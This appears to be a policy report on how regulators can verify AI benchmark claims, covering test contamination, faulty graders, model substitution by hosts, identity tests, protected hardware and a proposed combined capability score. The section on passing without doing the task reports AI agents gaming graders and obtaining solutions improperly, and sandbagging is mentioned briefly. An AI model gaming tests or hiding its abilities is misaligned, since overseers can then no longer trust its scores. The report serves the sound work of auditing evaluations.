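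Rewording the public questions is cheaper than writing new ones, and a model that has memorised the exact wording should score lower on the reworded questions. But in Singh's experiment, exposure raised Gemma's score on database tasks by 10.7 points with the original wording and by 10.3 points with a paraphrase, so comparing the two would have revealed less than half a point of the effect. A lower score is also hard to interpret, because *Humanity's First Exam* found that models sometimes fail harmless variants of questions that never leaked.

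Using questions published after a model's release avoids much of the problem of leaked questions. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on mathematics competitions within hours or days of each event. It also compares scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school competition, using human contestants' results to adjust for difficulty. A model that matched a given percentile of contestants in 2025 should match about the same percentile in 2024. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 edition than this predicted, and one scored about 40 points higher. The discrepancy was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent competition that is less likely to be in training data.

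Balunovic and colleagues spent only about $2,000 on model access to run this method with more than 50 models and 162 problems. But some problems in new competitions are not new. They found that 8 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 had already appeared online in a similar form, though these were mostly easy ones. Each competition is also small, and MathArena's June 2026 set of questions from recent mathematics papers has only 49 problems, according to LLM Reference, so each problem is worth about two percentage points.

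An official checking a launch-day claim this way must wait for the next competition and know that the company has not updated the model in the meantime. Even then, the result shows only whether the model's ability holds up on new questions and cannot confirm the score on the old ones.

### Marker strings and statistical traces

A marker string, or canary string, is a unique sequence of characters that a benchmark's makers put in its files. Developers can search for it to find and remove those files from their training data. Testers can ask a model to reproduce the string, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. If the model does so, it was almost certainly trained on a document that contained the string. The questions may still have leaked if it doesn't, because people can copy them without the marker.

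Testers use statistical methods to look for subtler traces of leaked questions. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and it tends to assign higher probabilities to text it has trained on. The signal from a single question is usually too weak to use, so testers combine the evidence from a whole dataset. Most of these methods require access to the probabilities, which major providers increasingly withhold.

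In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026), three leading methods gave the right answer in only 201 of 335 tests. One method compares the benchmark with similar text that the model has certainly never seen. It was right in 28 of 32 cases in the first experiment, but it gave false alarms when the comparison text differed too much from the benchmark. It counts a p-value below 0.1 as a detection, so even under ideal conditions it would wrongly flag one in ten models that had not been trained on the benchmark.

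Another method, CoDeC, shows the model other examples from the same dataset. If the examples make the model less confident, it may already have learned the data. In the same 32 cases, CoDeC flagged every dataset, including the half that the developers had kept out of training. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical detection cannot yet replace openness about training data.

*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to work without probabilities. The method checks whether the model predicts the next token correctly, first without and then with related text from the same dataset. Testing up to 16 positions in each of 100 documents takes at most 3,200 queries. On 11 open models, the method had about a 95% chance of ranking a dataset the model had trained on above one it had not.

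The method was much less useful on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as a chat assistant instead of continuing the text, and the expected token appeared in only about 1% of positions. Results for the Chinese models Kimi and DeepSeek were unclear. The method also requires the tester to write the start of the model's answer, which some providers no longer allow. The AI Office therefore cannot rely on it to check the most advanced models from outside.

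### Searching the training data

Developers can search their own training data for benchmark questions and publish what they find. *IronLLM* (2026), which presents a family of small language models, describes one search for five-word phrases shared with benchmarks and a second for examples with similar meanings. Outsiders cannot repeat such searches for a closed model unless the provider cooperates or a regulator compels it to.

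A search for matching phrases misses questions that someone has rewritten. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for "semantic duplicates", training examples that teach a model to solve a test question even though the wording differs. They searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3, using a 1% sample of its initial training text and all of its later training examples. Preparing this 260 GB of text for the search took about two days on eight high-end chips.

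Researchers found duplicates of 76% of the questions in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and of every question in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises. The best standard filter would have removed only 6.5% of the duplicates. The researchers also found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Olmo's developers had reported a score. The developers have since fixed that error.

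The figure for MBPP may overstate how many questions leaked. Its exercises include routine tasks such as flattening a nested list, which any large collection of code will contain. An AI model judged which pairs were duplicates, and with at least 100 candidates per question, even a small rate of false matches could have led it to flag nearly every question, so the researchers had a second model recheck the flagged pairs.

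Their training experiments are more worrying. They trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles in story form. Its score rose by about 20 points on both halves but stayed flat on a related benchmark, which was a weak control because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it. When duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, their estimate of the rate in real training data, scores on unseen MuSR questions still rose by 10 to 11 points.

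A hidden set that closely imitates a public one can miss contamination. An official who had kept the second half of MuSR secret would have found no gap between the model's scores on the two halves and might have cleared it. Officials therefore also need hidden tasks that measure the same ability in a different form. CAISI's private PortBench does roughly this for coding. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public SWE-bench Verified and by 16 on PortBench. But the less the hidden tasks resemble the public ones, the harder it is to tell contamination from a real weakness.

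Because no single method detects every kind of contamination, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that auditors record what access they had, how often their method gives false alarms, and how long the benchmark had been public when the model's training ended.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified suffered from both leaked questions and faulty grading. It contains 500 tasks from open-source projects. In each task, the model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and it passes if the new code passes tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024 after engineers had screened it for bad tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark for reasons set out in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

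OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded particular implementation details and rejected other correct solutions.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

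These percentages apply only to tasks that were difficult for o3, but they amount to 82 bad tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If no model could pass those tasks without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning referred to a feature that the tests required but the description did not. This information apparently came from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. Each could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions in detail, sometimes word for word. Because GPT-5 could see the answers, another model checked that it had not revealed too much.

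Anyone with paid access can question a model this way, and a word-for-word recital is much stronger evidence than a statistical trace. But a recital does not show how far the score is inflated, and OpenAI gave no estimate. OpenAI competes in the rankings it criticised, though it also reported contamination in its own model.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too. An AI-assisted review identified 200 broken tasks out of 731, and human engineers identified 249. Some tests were lenient enough to let incomplete fixes pass. The best score had reached 80.3%, so the top model must have passed some broken tasks, perhaps because the tests were lenient or because it had information about requirements that the description left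 out.

### Passing without doing the task

Lenient grading is a bigger problem when an AI agent can act on the system that tests it. CAISI searched its past test records for cheating, and Hamin and Edelman report the findings in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. They distinguish "solution contamination", in which the model gets improper access to the answer, from "grader gaming", in which it exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring.

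| Benchmark | Type of cheating | Share of records with a success due to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security challenges) | Solution contamination | At least 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | At least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | At least 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Grader gaming | At least 4.8% |

Most of these rates are too low to change a score much, but the rate on CVE-Bench could change a ranking. According to *How AI Agents Cheat Benchmarks*, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, achieved near-perfect scores on eight prominent agent benchmarks without solving a single task, which shows how weak graders can be. The researchers were deliberately trying to break the benchmarks, so their result does not show how often commercial models cheat.

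Officials can detect cheating by reading the records of what the agent did, but a small sample will often miss it. The code of practice asks for at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. At a cheating rate of 4.8%, five random records would include no cheating 78% of the time. At 0.3%, even 50 records would include none 86% of the time. CAISI suggests using AI tools to help review more records. The AI Office would need the full records to do this, either from the provider or from its own re-run.

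Hamin and Edelman also advise testers to close known loopholes, state the rules in the prompt and agree on what agents may do during each test. Different rules about internet access, for example, could produce different scores.

### Who could hold the hidden questions

The Commission's contractors are already building private tests for specific risks, but to judge whether a model matches the most advanced ones, officials would also need hidden questions that test general ability. Copying the public benchmarks would not serve every purpose. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) had AI models classify 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and found none that tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or develop AI autonomously.

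The AI Office could hold the questions itself, but its safety unit of about 40 people would have to write and maintain them alongside its other work. An outside research group would have more time but might depend on AI companies for money, as Epoch did when OpenAI funded FrontierMath. The Joint Research Centre seems a better fit, since it studies benchmarks and does not sell models. It could have universities write the questions. CAISI set a precedent in the US by building private benchmarks with academic institutions and other federal agencies, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses it.

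Anyone who holds test questions will gradually lose control of them, because the questions pass through the provider's servers each time an official tests a closed model through ordinary access. Zhang and colleagues believed that providers do not typically train on such queries, but still kept some GSM1k questions in reserve in case the rest leaked. A regulator could also ask providers for guarantees about how they log its queries.

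Scores leak information too. A company that can test many versions of a model can keep the one that happens to do best without seeing the hidden questions, as on Arena. Balunovic and colleagues count this selection as contamination. Officials could limit the number of attempts, report only whether the model passed, and replace questions regularly.

Balunovic and colleagues also object to private benchmarks in principle, because outsiders cannot verify the results and the owners may give some organisations special access. The objection is stronger when a score has legal consequences. A provider that argues its model lacks high-impact capabilities can consult the Commission's file before the Commission rejects that argument. If the file contains only a score on secret questions, the provider has little basis for contesting it, but if the file includes the questions, the provider can train its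 next model on them. The provider may have good reason to read the questions, since OpenAI found errors in SWE-bench Verified by reading its tasks and tests.

Partial disclosure would help. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, mixes public and private prompts to prevent gaming (Vanschoren, 2025, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an external study for the Joint Research Centre). Zhang and colleagues published 50 examples from GSM1k and promised to release the rest by June 2025. The Commission could similarly let independent experts inspect the hidden questions in confidence, then show the questions to the provider if they decided a case. It would have to replace the set after each such dispute, which could be expensive. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributors.

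## Getting access and confirming which model was tested

Officials can use hidden questions and careful statistics to learn about the model they test. To check a company's claim, they also need to know that this model earned the published score and is the one customers get.

### One name, several models

Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025 is the best-known case of a published score that came from a different model than the one released. Meta announced a rating of 1417 on LMArena, the voting site now called Arena, which put Llama 4 Maverick in second place. The announcement said the rating came from an "experimental chat version", which Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. When LMArena added the released version to its rankings a few days later, it came 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customised model, and tightened its rules.

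The claim was literally true, since the votes were real and Meta had mentioned the experimental version. It still misled anyone who took the rating as a guide to the model they could download. Not every Llama 4 score had this problem. Epoch AI's result for Maverick on GPQA Diamond differed from Meta's by no more than chance could explain.

A company can also test an early version and then keep training it. OpenAI's o3 changed between its first published scores and its release. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that developers often modify a model after outside evaluators have tested it. Safeguards can change a score even when the weights stay the same, as with Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

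Finally, a host may serve a cheaper model under the advertised name. Many companies host open-weight models for paying customers, and they can save money by sending some requests to a smaller model or by quantizing the advertised one, which means storing its parameters at lower precision.

A re-run may miss both kinds of substitution. Suppose a model that scores 86% answers 90% of requests, and a cheaper one that scores 70% answers the rest. The average score is 84.4%, and on a 500-question test a drop of 1.6 points could easily be due to chance. Quantization can be even harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, of 78.2% for Llama 3 70B and 77.8% for a quantized copy. A difference that small hardly affects the MMLU claim, but the copy may differ more on other tasks.

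### What the Commission can demand

If the Commission orders an evaluation under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can require the provider to give access to the model. Under Article 2 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), its decision must specify the technical means, tools and components to which the provider has to give access, the conditions, and a deadline. It may also set minimum requirements for performance, latency (response time) and throughput (the volume of requests the system can handle). These minimums matter because eight attempts at each of 500 questions make 4,000 requests, which would take almost three days at one a minute.

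The access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, and the provider may not impose constraints that materially impede it. The article lists several kinds of access, up to everything the provider's own employees have. The regulation does not match them to questions about benchmark scores, but each is useful for different ones:

| Access | What officials could do with it | Question it helps answer |
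|---|---|---|
| Programming interface (API) | Repeat the benchmark and collect sample answers | Does a re-run give the same score? |
| Internal access | Run the version that took the original test, if the company kept it | Does a re-run give the same score? |
| Source code | Read the harness, the filters and any rule that passes requests to another model | Was the test run as described? |
| Weights | Fingerprint the model, or train it further to bring out abilities it is withholding | Was the tested model the one on sale? Does the score reflect ability? |
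| Hosting infrastructure | See which weights and filters serve customers | Was the tested model the one on sale? |
| System state during use | Inspect and change what happens inside the model as it answers | Does the score reflect ability? |

Source code shows how the company's software would run a test today, but officials would need to request the original logs to see how an earlier test went. The list does not mention training data either, so officials would probably have to request it separately to check for leaked test questions.

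The Commission treats successive versions of a model as one model in law, so if an access decision asked only for "the model", the provider could offer whichever version suited it. Officials checking a benchmark claim should ask by name for both the version that was tested and the version customers use now.

Under the same article, the Commission may require a provider to disable logging that could track the Commission's use of the model, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This partly protects the secrecy of test questions, which still pass through the provider's servers, because the provider should not keep a copy. It also makes it harder for the provider to study the official test and adjust its model to match.

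### Access with and without safeguards

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, wanted the regulation to go further. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, argued on its behalf that evaluators need a version of the model without safety measures, to measure the most it can do, and a version with its safeguards, to measure the risk that remains after release. Testing only the released version could hide abilities that matter for systemic risk.

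The version without safeguards is also the relevant one when a provider seeks an exemption from the systemic-risk category, because the Commission disregards safeguards when assessing these requests. For benchmark claims aimed at customers, the relevant version is the one with safeguards on, since that is what they will use.

The adopted Article 2 does not mention the two versions. It allows employee-level access and requires providers to open every element needed for the evaluation, so a decision could probably cover both. But a provider might dispute this, and an explicit rule would have avoided the argument. Uuk also asked for evaluation periods that match the model's complexity, but Article 2 sets no minimum period.

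Providers can object that deeper access puts their most valuable property at risk. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its safeguards, and each extra copy is another target for thieves. In August 2026 the Commission asked developers how they prevent such theft. Source code and internal records may also contain trade secrets.

The regulation partly addresses this by requiring independent experts to commit to confidentiality and to security protocols, which the Commission must assess before appointing them, and by protecting business secrets in the Commission's files from disclosure. Officials could also access the weights on the provider's own machines instead of taking a copy. A provider could still reasonably object that access to weights is disproportionate when the only question is whether a re-run gives 86%. This objection would be much weaker if officials had grounds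 to suspect that the company had tested another version.

The power over logging raises a separate security problem. Companies use access logs to detect intruders, and a provider that turned them all off might not notice if someone stole an evaluator's password. The words "to the extent necessary" allow a compromise in which the provider records who connected and when, but not the questions or answers.

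### How ENISA came to test two frontier models

The clearest example so far of an EU body getting access to the most advanced models is ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It gained access through negotiation, and no Article 92 decision appears in public accounts.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could outperform people at finding and exploiting security flaws. By 11 May, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5, but Anthropic had not yet agreed to provide Mythos, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, could not yet say whether ENISA, the AI Office or another department would receive OpenAI's model. Also in May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for ENISA to get access to Mythos. In June, Anthropic agreed in principle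 to provide access.

On 10 September, Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA already had GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 3 September. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put the wait at about a week for Astra and five months for Mythos, but the five months run from Anthropic's April announcement. Mythos 5 had been available only since June, so the wait for that model was closer to three months. The comparison is also uneven because Astra was on general release, while Mythos 5 was available only to a limited group of approved partners.

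Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration ENISA received. Anthropic has also released a restricted version, Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. If ENISA reported that Mythos 5 had failed to break into a test network, readers could not tell whether the model was incapable of it or a filter had stopped it.

There was still no public sign of ENISA's results in early December 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, published its tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December. The summary of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the models were tested with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not reflect performance in public deployment. A similar statement from ENISA would settle the main uncertainty about its access.

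### Comparing samples of answers

An outsider who cannot see the weights can test whether two endpoints (the addresses to which customers' software sends requests) serve the same model. The tester sends both the same prompts many times and compares the overall pattern of answers, because individual answers will differ when words are generated partly at random.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Their preferred version compares two answers to the same prompt position by position and counts how often they have the same token. If x and x′ are answers from the reference model, y and y′ are answers from the endpoint under test, k is the number of matches and E is the average over many pairs, then

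MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Suppose the answers are 50 tokens long. On average, two reference answers match in 14 positions, two endpoint answers match in 16, and a reference answer matches an endpoint answer in 11. The statistic is 14 + 16 − 2 × 11 = 8. If the reference and the endpoint served the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the statistic would be close to zero. To find out how large a value chance can produce, the tester pools the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the statistic, typically 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value at least as large as the original, the tester concludes that the reference and the endpoint differ.

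Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with an average of ten answers each, or 250 answers from each side, and set the false-alarm rate at 5%. Their test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for changes such as quantization. It almost always detected a completely different model, but caught swaps between some closely related Llama models only about 75% of the time.

The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in the summer of 2024, using a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that one of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, a hosting company whose endpoints all passed. The results are more than two years old, so they are weak evidence of what these companies serve today.

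A different pattern of answers does not always mean a different benchmark score. On a coding test, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the MMD and the gap in accuracy. An official who detected a difference would still need to re-run the benchmark to find out whether it affected the claim.

### How a provider can defeat an identity test

The MMD test becomes much weaker if only some requests go to another model. Cai and colleagues found that when a quantized copy supplied 20% of the answers, the test detected it no more often than it would raise a false alarm. A dishonest provider could also recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model. Officials can make this harder by using new prompts and ordinary customer accounts that a provider cannot easily link to a regulator.

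Asking the model for its name is not a reliable way to confirm which model was tested. Models can often give their family correctly but not their size or precision, and a provider can instruct them to give another name.

Tests can also mistake a genuine model for a substitute, because hosting companies choose their own temperature settings and add their own system prompts, which change the answers even when the weights are genuine. *AgentProv* (2026) found that added system prompts caused text-based tests to flag honest providers for substitution. It proposes instead comparing which tools a model chooses to use, and its test told apart all 630 pairs of models examined.

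*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for these honest differences. The tester runs the claimed model locally and calculates how surprising each of the endpoint's answers is to it. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The score for a whole answer is

z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

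The tester first adjusts the assumed temperature until the scores centre on zero, to correct for changes that affect every answer. Then the tester counts the answers that still score above 3. A few will by chance, so the alarm threshold comes from running the real model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

With 200 requests, the method raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on any of 26 honest endpoints. When a substitute answered 10% of requests, the method caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and settings. It never caught the substitute in one combination, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model. In the paper's comparison, which used short answers and the same conditions, two older tests, including an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' method, caught none of the 10% substitutions. An audit cost less than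 $0.16 in access fees and took a few minutes on one chip.

### Finding a reference for a closed model

All these methods need a reference copy of the model. Anyone can download one if the model is open-weight, but only the provider has the weights of a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many verification methods assume privileged access that hosted services do not give.

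Officials have two practical alternatives. They can save a few hundred answers on launch day and compare them with later ones. This would show whether the model had changed since launch, but not whether the launch version earned the published score. They can also demand the recorded answers from the company's own benchmark run and compare them with fresh answers from the public endpoint, using the same questions and settings. This would link the endpoint directly to the claim, but it would not work if the company supplied false records or recognised the questions, and a model's long private reasoning might complicate the comparison. With an Article 2 decision, officials could instead run the tested version themselves and use its answers as the reference.

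### A signed result from protected hardware

Statistical tests can show that two models probably differ, but they cannot prove that the models are identical. Cryptography can prove this if the provider cooperates. The simplest tool is a hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. Changing a single parameter gives a completely different hash, so matching hashes show that two models have the same weights without revealing them.

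A company could calculate the hash on the day of the test, and officials could later compare it with the hash of the weights that serve customers. But they would have to trust the company to have fingerprinted the right file. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that removes much of this trust by running the whole test in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner cannot read or change. It works as follows:

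1. The sealed environment starts from a published software image. The hardware measures the software and signs the measurement with a secret key that nobody can extract.
2. The provider and the tester check the signature and confirm that the software is a version they trust.
3. The provider encrypts the weights, and the tester encrypts the questions and the grading code, so that only the sealed environment can open them. Neither party sees the other's material.
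4. The software calculates fingerprints of the weights, the code and the questions.
5. It runs the benchmark and produces a score.
6. The hardware signs a statement that links the fingerprints to the score, and the statement goes into a public log.

A provider can then serve customers from the same kind of environment. Before answering, the software checks that the model's fingerprint matches the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the tested model and its score.

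This would have exposed the Llama 4 problem at once. Anyone could have downloaded Maverick, calculated its fingerprint and seen that it did not match the one on the signed rating.

The prototype ran a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on Amazon's protected processors. It generated 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip (GPU), and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of an ordinary processor without the protection.

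Most of the overhead comes from not using a GPU. Cai and colleagues tested a similar model on an Nvidia H100, a GPU with its own protected mode. That mode reduced throughput by 15% for a single request and by less than 3% for 64 simultaneous requests. A slowdown that small would be acceptable for verifying a benchmark score, but it was measured on a model that fits on one GPU. The largest models need several GPUs, and Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that protected mode did not yet work across more than one.

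The prototype also had to quantize the model to fit it into memory. The quantized model scored 51.4% on MMLU, while the fuller version on a GPU scored 58.9%. The signed result was genuine, but it was for a weaker model than the one a company would want to sell. The system can sign a statement that one model is a quantized copy of another, but their scores can still differ.

A fingerprint of the weights alone also does not cover the safeguards, so Mythos 5 and Fable 5 would have the same fingerprint despite their different scores. For a benchmark claim, the signed statement would need to cover the weights, filters, harness and settings. The prototype publishes only a total, but officials should also get item-level results.

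Even a complete statement would not reveal contamination or sandbagging. Its reliability also depends on the hardware maker's security, and researchers have found several ways to attack protected chips. Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that existing chips could withstand a well-funded state. A company trying to improve its marketing poses less of a threat, so the same chips may be good enough for checking benchmark scores.

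### Proof by mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof does not require trusting a chip. The provider publishes a commitment, which works like a fingerprint of its weights, and then proves mathematically that a particular answer came from those weights. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights.

Cryptographic proofs that a particular model was run take much longer to produce than to check. *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM, an early proof system for language models, took 803 seconds to prove one forward pass (one run of the network) for a 13-billion-parameter model. For a 7-billion-parameter model, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds to produce a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. The second paper's own scheme takes milliseconds, but it checks only one path through the network and reveals the weights along that path.

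Proving has since become much faster. *Sable* (2026) gives proving times per parameter and token of about 30 trillionths of a second for zkLLM and 0.56 trillionths for FlashProve, a newer system. The FlashProve figure counts only the parameters the model uses for each token. Part of the improvement comes from faster hardware.

Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters per token and writes 10,000 tokens for each of 500 questions. At zkLLM's rate, proving the whole benchmark run would take about 175 days on one machine. At FlashProve's rate, it would take about 78 hours. A company could do that for an important claim, though not for every customer request. But nobody seems to have shown that the rate holds for such a large model, and FlashProve's figure comes from texts of about 1,000 tokens, while longer answers would take more time per token to prove.

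Another problem is that most of these systems prove a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, while real services use faster, less exact calculations, so the two can give different answers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) addresses this by proving randomly chosen parts of the real calculation. The proof took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. At its default settings, the method accepts an answer even if just under half of the calculation is wrong. These settings would catch a provider that used a cheaper model for the whole answer, but not one that carefully mixed two models. Stricter settings are possible but require more computation.

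Protected hardware is therefore the more practical choice for now, with a measured performance overhead of a few percent on a suitable chip. Zero-knowledge proofs may become useful for occasional, high-stakes claims where the parties do not trust the same hardware maker.

### What the large platforms sign today

Commercial testing services do not yet offer this kind of evidence. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examined four large AI platforms in September 2026 and found that three had tools for evaluating models: Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and OpenAI. None cryptographically signed the results, so customers have to trust that nobody has altered the report and that the test ran as described. OpenAI had scheduled its evaluation platform to close on 30 November.

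Adding a signature to an evaluation report would be a modest change, since Anthropic and Google already sign pieces of their models' reasoning so that their systems can recognise them when a customer's software sends them back. The signature would show that nobody had edited the report since the platform issued it. It would mean more when Amazon tests another company's model than when Google tests its own, because a company can sign a misleading report about its own model.

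A signature from protected hardware would be stronger, but none of the four platforms provides one for its models through its API. Ansari attributes this to product decisions, since the underlying technology is already on the market, and thinks companies could comply within two to three years if a regulator required it.

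## A proposed common capability score

A signed result or a matching re-run can establish what a model scored, but the AI Act sets no score above which a model counts as one of the most advanced. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests identifying such models by combining a model's scores on several benchmarks into one number and comparing it with the number for a reference model.

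The three are outside experts who wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre. Its editors ask readers to treat it as the authors' opinion, not as Commission policy. The authors leave open whether their method would suit classifying models under the Act.

### Choosing the benchmarks

Hobbhahn and colleagues set five conditions for including a benchmark:

- Researchers and companies generally accept it. Signs of this include more than 100 citations and regular use in companies' own comparisons of leading models.
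- It measures general ability or adds a skill that the other benchmarks lack.
- It is not saturated. A benchmark counts as saturated once the three most capable models are within one percentage point of the highest possible score.
- All its questions are public, so that providers can test their own models. The regulator could add hidden test sets.
- It costs no more than about $1,000 in access fees, and one skilled person can set it up and run it within three days.

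The regulator would have the final say on most of these. It could, for example, lower the ceiling of a benchmark whose answer key contains mistakes.

The suggested basket has six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, with ten options each. GPQA Diamond covers graduate-level science. MATH Level 5 contains the 1,324 hardest test questions in a collection of competition problems, according to Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5*. HumanEval is a set of programming exercises. SWE-bench Verified tests agents on software repairs, and MLE-bench tests them on machine-learning engineering.

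The agent benchmarks are expensive, so the proposed score would use the "lite" version of MLE-bench and only 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. At GPT-6 Astra's average price for coding-agent work in September 2026, those 50 tasks cost about $355, while all 500 would cost well over the limit. Using fewer tasks makes the margin of error much wider.

The proposal also specifies the test setup. On the question-and-answer tests, models reason step by step, are given no worked examples and run at a temperature of 1. They take MMLU-Pro once and the other question-and-answer tests three times. Agents get a command line, Python and an editing tool. The regulator could supply this setup ready to run in Inspect.

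### From four scores to one

The paper demonstrates the method by running 33 models on the first four benchmarks and putting the results in a table. It then uses principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of summarising many related measurements with a few numbers.

Plotting two benchmarks against each other, with a dot for each model, produces a long, slanted cloud of dots, because models that do well on one test usually do well on the other. PCA finds the line through the cloud along which the dots are most spread out. This direction is the first principal component, and a model's position along it is its combined score. With four benchmarks, the chart would need four axes, but the calculation works the same way.

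The authors first standardise each benchmark, so that one with widely scattered results does not dominate. The combined score is

Score = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ)/sᵢ

Here xᵢ is the model's score on benchmark i, mᵢ is the average score of all the models on that benchmark, sᵢ measures the spread of their scores, and wᵢ is the benchmark's weight in the first component. A model that is exactly average on every benchmark gets zero. Once the table is fixed, the score can be calculated by multiplying each of the four benchmark scores by a fixed multiplier, adding the products and subtracting 5.25. The worked example below lists the multipliers.

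GPQA Diamond has the largest multiplier because the models' scores on it were closest together. The underlying weights wᵢ are almost equal.

Mistral Large 2, in its November 2024 version, makes a useful worked example:

| Benchmark | Score | Multiplier | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.697 | 2.60 | 1.812 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.419 | 3.27 | 1.370 |
| MATH Level 5 | 0.556 | 2.30 | 1.279 |
| HumanEval | 0.866 | 1.98 | 1.715 |

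The products add up to 6.176, and subtracting 5.25 gives 0.93. The study lists 0.94, because its authors calculated with unrounded multipliers.

The threshold is the score of a model that the regulator considers borderline. For illustration, the authors picked GPT-4o, which scored 0.99. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, reached that level. Mistral Large 2 fell just short and would have reached it with four more correct answers on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond.

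Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how much the ranking changes when the data change and concluded that it is robust enough for practical purposes. Dropping any one benchmark reversed the order of at most about 23 of the 528 pairs of models. But a regulator cares most about the models near the threshold, and a few reversals there could decide a case. Without HumanEval, which Hobbhahn and colleagues already suspected was saturated, Mistral Large 2 averages 55.7% on the remaining three tests and GPT-4o 55.0%, so the two models swap places.

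The first component accounts for 69% of the variation in the table. The authors interpret it as general capability but acknowledge that nobody has fully shown what such components mean. They also offer a simpler version, a plain average that gives each benchmark the same weight. It puts the same nine models at or above GPT-4o as the first component does, so the regulator would lose little by using the average, which is easier to explain in court.

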